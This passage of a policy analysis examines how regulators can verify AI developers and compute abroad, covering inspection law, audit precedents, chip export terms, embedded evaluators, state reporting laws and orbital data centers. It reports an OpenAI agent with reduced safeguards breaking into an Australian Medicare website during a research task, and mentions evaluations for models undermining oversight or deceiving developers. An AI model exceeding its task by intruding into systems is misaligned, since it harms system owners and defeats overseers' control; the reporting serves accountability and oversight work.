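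A provider that ignores a demand for information or an inspection faces a fine of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. A company with annual turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months. That is 0.5% of its annual turnover, a sixth of the maximum fine under the AI Act.

DORA is much weaker outside the EU, where Article 36 governs inspections. The supervisor must consider the visit necessary, and the visit must relate directly to services for EU financial firms. The provider must consent. The supervisor must also notify the host country's authority, which must not object. A provider that withholds consent does not seem to face the daily fine, since DORA makes its consent a condition of the visit. The supervisor then has to rely on the facts and documents it has, and can take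 the failed visit into account in its recommendations.

On paper, a bank's contract can give its supervisor more access abroad than DORA gives the supervisor directly. A provider that signed such a contract has arguably consented in advance, but it cannot waive the host country's right to object. According to Pinsent Masons, a memorandum in which EU and British regulators agreed to cooperate on overseeing these providers revealed differences in the regulators' powers to inspect sites. The rules for audits outside Europe are less settled. ESMA's *Clarification on DORA Audits for Non-European ICT Service Providers* (2025), a page from the EU's securities regulator, lists a question about whether these audits would work in the same way as audits in Europe, and marks it as rejected.

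DORA could not be used to inspect an AI training run in a hall next to a bank's servers, because the run has nothing to do with the bank. The AI Act's powers over general-purpose models do not cover a data center company that only rents out chips. But the EU could copy DORA's method by requiring developers that sell models in Europe to rent chips only under contracts that give the AI Office access to the site and the usage records. This would not help with developers that own their data centers, and the host country could still refuse to admit officials.

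### How a delisting threat opened Chinese audit files

American regulators gained access to audit firms in China by threatening Chinese companies' American listings. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including firms abroad. China would not let it inspect firms there, partly because it regarded some audit files as state secrets. Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022) describes a stand-off of more than a decade, during which the Chinese companies kept their listings.

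In 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the Act, a company's shares would lose access to American markets if the PCAOB could not fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row, according to The National Law Review's *PCAOB confirms complete access to inspect and investigate Chinese auditing firms*. In December 2021, the PCAOB named 35 audit firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong that it could not inspect. The Securities and Exchange Commission then identified more than 170 Chinese companies that used these firms, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*.

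Chinese authorities signed an agreement with the PCAOB on August 26, 2022, and PCAOB staff carried out inspections in Hong Kong from September to November, according to The National Law Review's *PCAOB'S Vacating 2021 Determination Under HFCAA Lowers the Risk of Delisting* (2022). The PCAOB judged its access by whether it could choose the firms and audits without Chinese involvement, see complete files and question anyone who had worked on the audits. On December 15, it announced that it had full access and withdrew its finding against China, which restarted the countdown to delisting. Deloitte's *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Firms* (2022) quotes its chair, Erica Williams, as saying that access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She had an interest in crediting Congress, but the timing supports her claim, since China had refused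 for years and agreed about 20 months after the HFCAA passed.

Vedder's *PCAOB issues new HFCA Act determination report* notes that the decision concerned only whether inspectors could see the files, not whether the audits were good, and that inspectors had already found numerous deficiencies. The inspection reports that followed in May 2023 covered eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and in seven of them the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. In November 2023, the PCAOB fined three Chinese audit firms and four people a total of $7.9 million.

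Congress strengthened the threat at the end of 2022 by shortening the period from three years to two. The PCAOB continued its inspections in 2023 and 2024 and did not renew its finding against China in either year. In March 2025, 286 Chinese companies worth about $1.1 trillion still had American listings, so both sides had a lot to lose. Beijing can end the access at any time, and the PCAOB has said it would then immediately reconsider its finding.

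However, some of the most sensitive files may have escaped inspection. On August 12, 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Leaving a market protects a company's files from future inspections, so companies with secrets have a stronger incentive to leave.

### Drug factories that turn inspectors away

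Since 2012, American law has treated a drug as "adulterated" if the owner, operator or agent of the factory that made it delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not have to find anything wrong with the drug itself. It can stop drugs at the border if they appear adulterated, which is much easier than proving in court what happened in a foreign factory.

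The rule covers delay as well as refusal of entry. Examples in FDA guidance include a factory that rejects a proposed inspection date without a reasonable explanation, or leaves an inspector in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the necessary documents. A factory may still ask for a delay if it has a good reason. The rule removes much of the benefit of stalling, which is useful for any inspection where evidence can disappear within hours.

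The FDA has nevertheless often given foreign factories weeks of notice, and in May 2025 it said it would make more unannounced visits abroad. Inspectors also need visas. In the early 2010s, the United States complained that China was slow to issue them, and the 2012 rule helps little in such cases because it concerns the conduct of the factory's owner, operator or agent. The delisting law instead applies when a foreign authority's position prevents the inspection. An AI rule would need to cover both situations, since either the operator or its government might keep inspectors out.

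A ban can also hurt the country that imposes it. In November 2022, FDA inspectors visited a factory in India run by Intas, which supplied about half of America's cisplatin, a common cancer drug. They found bags of shredded documents. Intas stopped production, the United States ran short of cisplatin, and the FDA arranged to import a version from China that it had not approved. A factory owner who knows that patients depend on its product may reasonably doubt that the FDA will impose a ban.

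### Whether AI markets offer the same leverage

In both the audit and the drug case, the United States controlled a large market that suppliers could not easily replace, and it could shut them out without proving what they were hiding. It could also tell which products or shares to exclude. China's agreement mattered in the audit case, and China had a strong reason to agree because hundreds of its companies stood to lose. China has been less accommodating over Nuctech, a single company, and has ordered everyone in the country not to cooperate with the European Commission in that case.

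The EU has similar leverage over American AI developers, which earn a good deal there and can be fined for refusing access to a model. Its leverage over Moonshot is weaker, because a ban on the company's services would not stop people from downloading K3. The ban would also deprive Moonshot only of future business, whereas delisting can immediately reduce the value of a company's existing shares.

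Dependence on an AI model could weaken a regulator's threat to withdraw it from the market, as it does with cancer drugs. If hospitals, banks and ministries have built their systems on one company's model, a regulator will hesitate to withdraw it after the company refuses an inspection. Regulators could make the threat more credible by demanding access before a model enters the market, when few people depend on it.

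Audit files are also easier to inspect than a training cluster. Chinese firms could take them to Hong Kong, so the PCAOB did not need access to a building on the mainland. AI developers could likewise bring training logs to a third country, but inspectors would still need a way to verify that the logs were complete.

American chips are probably the benefit Chinese developers value most. ByteDance and Moonshot have gone to considerable trouble to rent them abroad, so making inspection access a condition of getting the chips may succeed where a ban on selling AI services would not.

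### Access terms attached to chip exports

An export license can set conditions on where chips go, who uses them and what the buyer must report. End-use checks by American officials depend on this leverage, because a buyer that refuses a check may get no more chips. American law generally keeps license applications confidential, so outsiders rarely learn what a particular buyer has promised.

One public set of access terms is the Validated End User program, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended to data centers in October 2024. A data center that joins can receive approved chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, it must accept on-site reviews by American officials and meet inventory and reporting requirements. BIS can also consider the host government's promises. If the data center turns reviewers away, BIS can revoke its status. The data center would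 then need individual licenses, which it would be unlikely to get after refusing an inspection. But joining is voluntary, and an operator with something to hide is likely to apply for ordinary licenses or buy from a smuggler instead.

The American rule on remote access also works through suppliers, giving them good reason to require data centers by contract to disclose their customers. Nvidia's requirement that foreign neoclouds install Fleet Intelligence is also an access term, but Nvidia sets it and could change it without congressional approval.

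These arrangements become harder to enforce once the chips arrive. A buyer with 35,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second could expel the inspectors and still finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days, even if the United States blocked every later shipment. Exporters can keep more leverage by delivering in small batches and checking each batch before sending the next. Buyers' need for repairs, software updates and, after a few years, newer chips also gives exporters leverage, but none of this would stop a buyer that cared mainly about one large run.

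### Microsoft, G42 and the Gulf

In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose ties to China had worried American officials. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also announced a binding agreement on security and responsible use of AI, which they had developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. They have described it in general terms but do not appear to have published the full text, so outsiders cannot tell whether it lets American officials enter a data center.

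The New York Times reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. Courts in most countries will enforce an arbitration award, so Microsoft would not have to rely on Emirati judges. Smith also described plans to keep model weights in a physically separate part of the data center with restricted access.

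If these reports are right, the American government depends on Microsoft to notice a violation and act on it. Microsoft has people on site and knows the technology much better than an embassy officer would. But it also owns part of G42 and earns money from the partnership, so it may prefer to settle a breach quietly. The government can also pressure Microsoft through the export licenses it needs for the chips. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates under earlier licenses, and that a license from that September allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more.

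In May 2025, the United States and the Emirates announced a larger project, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. According to their published statements, G42 will build it, American companies will run much of the computing, and the Emirates promise to align their security rules with American ones and prevent diversion of the technology. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would allow imports of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, though the announcement did not include the 500,000 figure.

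In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, of up to 35,000 GB300 chips or their equivalent each. It said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them in detail. They may include site visits or daily inventories, or they may involve little more than a quarterly form. Because the details are not public, outside researchers cannot check whether the United States enforces the requirements and have to take its word for it.

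### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some AI companies have offered access without any government requiring it. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. An employee in San Francisco can read the logs of a training run in Texas or Abu Dhabi, so an evaluator with the same login could read them without visiting either place. However, the evaluator would see only what the company's own systems recorded and could not physically count the chips.

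Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Faculty directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. When it named Faculty, Anthropic was still working out what the evaluators could see and how they would report.

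OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, depending on the assessment. This access covers much more than a regulator can see through a public interface.

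The assessments themselves are short and narrow:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior.
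- METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The two sides have not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have much less access than Altman promised. They cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. They may hold a grudge, but they know what an OpenAI employee can normally see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive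 than the pledge.

OpenAI's control over people and information may matter more than the length of the visits. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can select which employees Apollo interviews and can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. These limits resemble managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Convention requires a host to address the inspectors' concern in another way, and OpenAI has no such duty.

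What evaluators may publish has also been disputed. Amodei had said that they should publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports. Under the November terms, Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions and when OpenAI has declined to confirm an employee's account.

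Most of this work has yet to be done. If the pilots began when OpenAI announced them, Transluce should finish around the end of December 2026 and Apollo in March 2027. METR and Redwood Research conducted the most substantial outside investigation so far, into the Hugging Face attack, before the pilots existed.

### The auditor in the White House accord

Six companies made a broader promise on September 29, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports.

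The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its own. The auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company could therefore pass with weak controls if they worked as it intended. OpenAI says its November pilots support its commitments under the accord, so this part of the promise has at least led to signed agreements.

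No government can force the companies to continue. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its message as "police yourselves". A company can end a pilot, decline to renew it or offer the next evaluator less access. Evaluators can object publicly or withdraw, but they have little bargaining power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they depend on the companies they assess and have no uniform rules.

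A company that breaks a public promise may face some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as consumer deception, and it could try the same argument against an AI company that advertised independent audits and then blocked them. But such a case would come only after the company had blocked the audits. Unless a statute requires audits, a government that wants evaluators to keep their access has to make it a condition of something the company needs, such as a public contract or permission to sell a new model.

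## Reporting duties and required audits

A reporting duty requires a company to give the authority information, so it can work the same way whether the chips are in Ohio, Malaysia or orbit. Officials do not have to enter a building or ask another government for help, but they do need a way to compel the company, such as the power to fine it. Reporting can also alert them to events they would not have thought to investigate, whereas they use a power of entry only once they have a reason to look.

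Advance notice of a large training run gives officials the most time to act. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. A company that plans a run months ahead should therefore report before the run starts, but it might wait until the run passes the threshold. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example does so on about the third day of its 29-day run, so a notice two weeks later would arrive on about day 17, with the run more than half finished.

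Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights. Periodic risk reports cover what might go wrong, including with models that a company uses only internally and that no customer or outside tester sees. Compute providers can also report who rented chips, how many and for how long. They may have less reason than the developer to hide a large training run.

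### The main reporting laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have extra duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use SB 53's two thresholds and take effect on January 1, 2027.

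The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for these reports.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; large ones also send risk summaries | Critical safety incidents; risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days; summaries normally every three months | $1 million per violation |
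| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries normally every three months | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus an annual audit from 2028 | State emergency management agency; incidents and audits also go to the attorney general | Incidents within 72 hours; audit report within 30 days of receipt | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
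| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Notice of large models; serious incidents; safety reports under the code | The Commission's AI Office | Notice within two weeks; first incident report within 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three state laws also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

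The deadlines start at different moments. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which a company could take to mean the end of its internal investigation. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three laws let developers amend a report later, so a company has little reason to delay the first one until it has checked every detail.

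The state laws define an incident narrowly. Stealing or altering a model, or losing control of it, counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage) and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer might therefore not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the thief had not yet used them.

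The periodic summaries have a similar weakness in California, where a large developer may replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one of its choosing. New York and Illinois require officials to agree to the change. The summaries are also confidential. California legislators removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure rules late in the process, according to a California Legislature analysis.

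The penalties for missing a deadline apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trained a model above the threshold would have to report an incident in any of the three states, but would face no fine under these laws for failing to do so.

### Whether it matters where the chips are

None of these laws exempts a developer because its chips are abroad. The RAISE Act, as the New York State Legislature passed it, covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", so it applies to a company that trains a model in Abu Dhabi and sells access to it in Manhattan. Training or running a model in a New York data center would presumably also bring a company under the law, but moving the chips elsewhere would not exempt it while it still had customers in the state. SB 53 has no comparable clause on location, and the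 EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts models on the European market, wherever the company is based.

The amount of computation matters more. Under the assumptions in the earlier example, training a model like Moonshot's K3 takes roughly 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold but well below the threshold in the three state laws, so none of them would cover such a model even if its developer had trained it in California.

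The laws also do not expressly require developers to disclose where their chips are. California requires developers to publish reports covering matters such as a model's intended uses and risk assessments. The documentation required under the AI Act includes the amount of computation and the training time, but has no specific entry for the site. An official who received every required report might still not know which country to ask for access.

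In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to report large training runs and the location and total computing power of large computing clusters. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that would cover companies' plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

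An EU energy rule requires data centers located in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power demand to report their energy use every year. These reports can help officials find large sites in Europe, but they do not show who used the chips or for what. The rule also does not cover a European company's cluster in Malaysia.

### What the Illinois audits will cover

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law left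 out this requirement.

Each large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

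The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's transparency rules, including whether it has followed its own safety framework and sent its risk summaries. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor could ask whether anyone searches the logs for incidents. But the law does not require auditors to count chips, visit data centers or test the models. As under the White House accord, a company whose own rules are weak could still pass.

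The company must give auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it may make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These limits help protect secrets, but they would make it harder for an auditor to compare thousands of log entries with the company's account.

State officials may see less than the auditor does. The developer must publish the audit report and send it to the state within 30 days, but with redactions to protect trade secrets and security. Even if officials request the report, the Illinois General Assembly entitles them only to a redacted version. The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could try to obtain it in a lawsuit.

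### The Medicare break-in

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. A minister released those pages to Parliament on November 23 at a senator's request.

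The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare site's server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed others, and created a small test file. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

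| Australian Eastern time | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, 4 to 5 a.m. (June 18 in the United States) | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
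| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness in its site | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |
| September 24 | The government's announcement is public in Australia | 97 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the gap was 83 days. OpenAI took about 54 days to detect the break-in and another 29 to report it.

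A legal deadline would have shortened only the 29 days between August 12 and OpenAI's email to the government. An Australian 72-hour rule, counted from August 12, would have required the email by August 15, 26 days before it was sent. A 15-day rule would have required it by August 27. Even if OpenAI had written as soon as it recorded the incident, the government would have learned of it nearly eight weeks after it happened.

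OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. This is a weak reason for waiting, because a short first notice would have let Services Australia close the hole while OpenAI finished its review. The 54 days are easier to understand, because OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. But a company that runs agents with reduced safeguards on the open internet could check those runs first.

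Some of the delay occurred in Australia. OpenAI emailed a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed for almost 36 hours. The agency took another four days to confirm the weakness. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called OpenAI's choice of channel unacceptable. A reporting law would need to name an office that answers at any hour and can alert the rest of the government. Otherwise, a company could meet its deadline without anyone reading the report.

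None of the American state laws would clearly have required a report. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent got around the restrictions on an Australian website rather than OpenAI's own monitoring. Only California's law was in force that summer, and reports under it go to a California office, which may pass them to other state bodies and the federal government. New York's law gives the office that receives reports more freedom to share them with "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign government. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the event better, but a report under the code would have gone to Brussels.

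Australia's data breach rules mainly require the breached organization to report, which works only if it notices the breach. Services Australia had not noticed, and Cyprus Mail reports that the government's investigation would also examine why. Australian officials might never have known about the breach without OpenAI's email.

Once they knew, Australian authorities could examine their own server, test the weakness and check other sites. Early statements mentioned possible activity on three more government websites, but later checks found that OpenAI's systems had used those normally and seen only public information, according to Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*. The server's logs were the best independent evidence of what the agent had taken. If the agency had kept them for only 90 days, they would have expired on September 17, a week after OpenAI's email.

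The records of the agent's instructions and of each step it took were with OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI offered a briefing and "supporting evidence", but it could decide what to include. Australia's CLOUD Act agreement with the United States lets Australian investigators send some orders directly to American providers. It is designed for data that companies hold for their users, so it probably does not cover the records of an internal test. Police could request those records under a treaty, but that could take months. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack read such records only because OpenAI invited them to.

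The government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but prosecutors usually have to prove intent, and OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend". ITPro reports that the taskforce will also consider whether the law is suited to capable AI. According to Information Age, the incident has given the government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation, possibly in 2027. A duty to report intrusions by one's own AI agents to a named government contact would address the part of the delay that a law can most easily shorten.

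### Whether officials can rely on a company's own account

A report can contain only what the company knows and is willing to disclose. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that self-reporting by AI companies may become less reliable as their incentives to obscure the results grow. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had nothing to report for 54 days because it did not yet know what had happened. A company can even benefit from not looking for problems if its reporting deadline starts at discovery. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring companies to search their logs, and auditors can check that they do.

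California, New York and Illinois prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Such a ban helps even officials who cannot visit the chips, because they can compare a company's written statements with evidence that appears later. A company that lies in a report also commits a separate violation, which may be easier to prove than the conduct it was hiding.

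The state fines are small, however. California's legislators cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the company thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine is $100,000, much less than the likely cost of delaying a major release. By contrast, a company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $300 million under the EU's AI Act. The state fines may still deter a company that fears the resulting bad publicity or lawsuits.

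Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to any employee who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that these employees can bring such cases themselves and recover their legal fees.

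SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and the final version excludes contractors. Other employees in California can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law. But the person most likely to notice an undeclared cluster may be a technician in Malaysia who works for the data center company, and neither law is likely to help that person. Illinois copied California's definition of a covered employee. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, although the state's general labor law protects some employees who report dangers to the public. EU law protects contractors as well as employees who report breaches of the AI Act, but it is unclear how far it would help someone who works outside the EU.

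Whistleblowers are also unpredictable, since officials cannot decide when one will come forward. They could compare reports from developers and compute providers routinely. Heim and colleagues liken compute providers to banks, which have to identify their customers and keep records so that the authorities can trace illegal money. The comparison is a short calculation:

unexplained computation = chips rented × time × speed achieved − computation the developer reported

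Suppose a provider bills a developer for 50,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The developer could have performed about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer reports a single run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP remain unexplained. The developer may have used them for failed experiments or for answering customers' questions, so the gap does not prove a violation. But officials can ask the provider and the developer about it separately.

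A developer could rent half the chips from each of two providers, and then neither would see enough computation to suspect a run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Officials would have to add the two reports together, which they could do only if both named the same customer. A developer that rented through subsidiaries or front companies would prevent officials from matching the reports unless the providers had checked who controlled those companies.

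In January 2024, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a powerful model that could help with cyberattacks. The department seems never to have issued a final rule. The reports on training depended on Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked. The identity checks rest on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still require them. The November 2026 rule on remote access does not substitute for the draft rule, because it does not require regular reports to the government.

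Heim and colleagues also wanted providers to record domestic customers who use enough computation to train a frontier model. They warned that developers might move to countries with looser rules unless many governments adopted the same system. Some of the largest developers run their own data centers, so they would write both reports, and comparing the two would reveal little more than bookkeeping errors. The nearest independent records in those cases are the chip maker's sales and the power company's bills, but none of the laws in the table requires either company to send them to an AI regulator.

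## Data centers in orbit

An orbital data center makes its own electricity from sunlight, so officials cannot check its operator's reports against a power company's bills. They also cannot visit it, so any inspection of the hardware has to happen before launch. They still have some time to prepare, because the AI computers in orbit today are tiny.

### What is in orbit and what has only a license

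The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and used it a month later to train the first AI model in space, according to the data center company Introl. China launched the satellite Supercomputing-1 in September 2026. In October, Google launched a test satellite with four of its own AI chips and 1,000 watts of solar power, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk's 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

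The planned systems are much larger. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites as a network of orbital data centers called Starmind. The FCC licenses American satellites because they use radio. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked it to refuse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

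A Starmind satellite would be 70 to 75 meters across, with solar panels producing up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. The first design has 120 kilowatts for computing. If each chip and its supporting electronics use 1.2 kilowatts, one satellite can run about 100 chips. A group of 1,000 satellites would then have about 100,000 chips, as many as the cluster that finishes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, but could match its speed only if the laser links between the satellites were fast enough. Even one satellite would exceed the draft superintelligence treaty's registration threshold of 16 H100s.

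The license sets four deadlines, and SpaceX loses the authorization if it misses them. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists the deadlines.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Average increase since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | n/a |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 137 a day |
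| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 365 a day |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 a day |

SpaceX's existing internet network, Starlink, has just over 11,000 satellites.

The FCC lacked the data to decide one part of SpaceX's request, so it postponed that decision. SpaceX had asked to leave some old satellites in disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead of letting them burn up in the atmosphere. IBTimes UK reports that SpaceX must file a new application, with a final plan for avoiding debris, before it deploys any satellite above 600 kilometers. But according to iXBT's *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), it needs further permission only for satellites that it does not intend to burn up. The difference could affect most of the network, because iXBT puts nearly all the planned satellites between 686 and 1,002 kilometers, although other outlets report that the layers start at 500 or 550.

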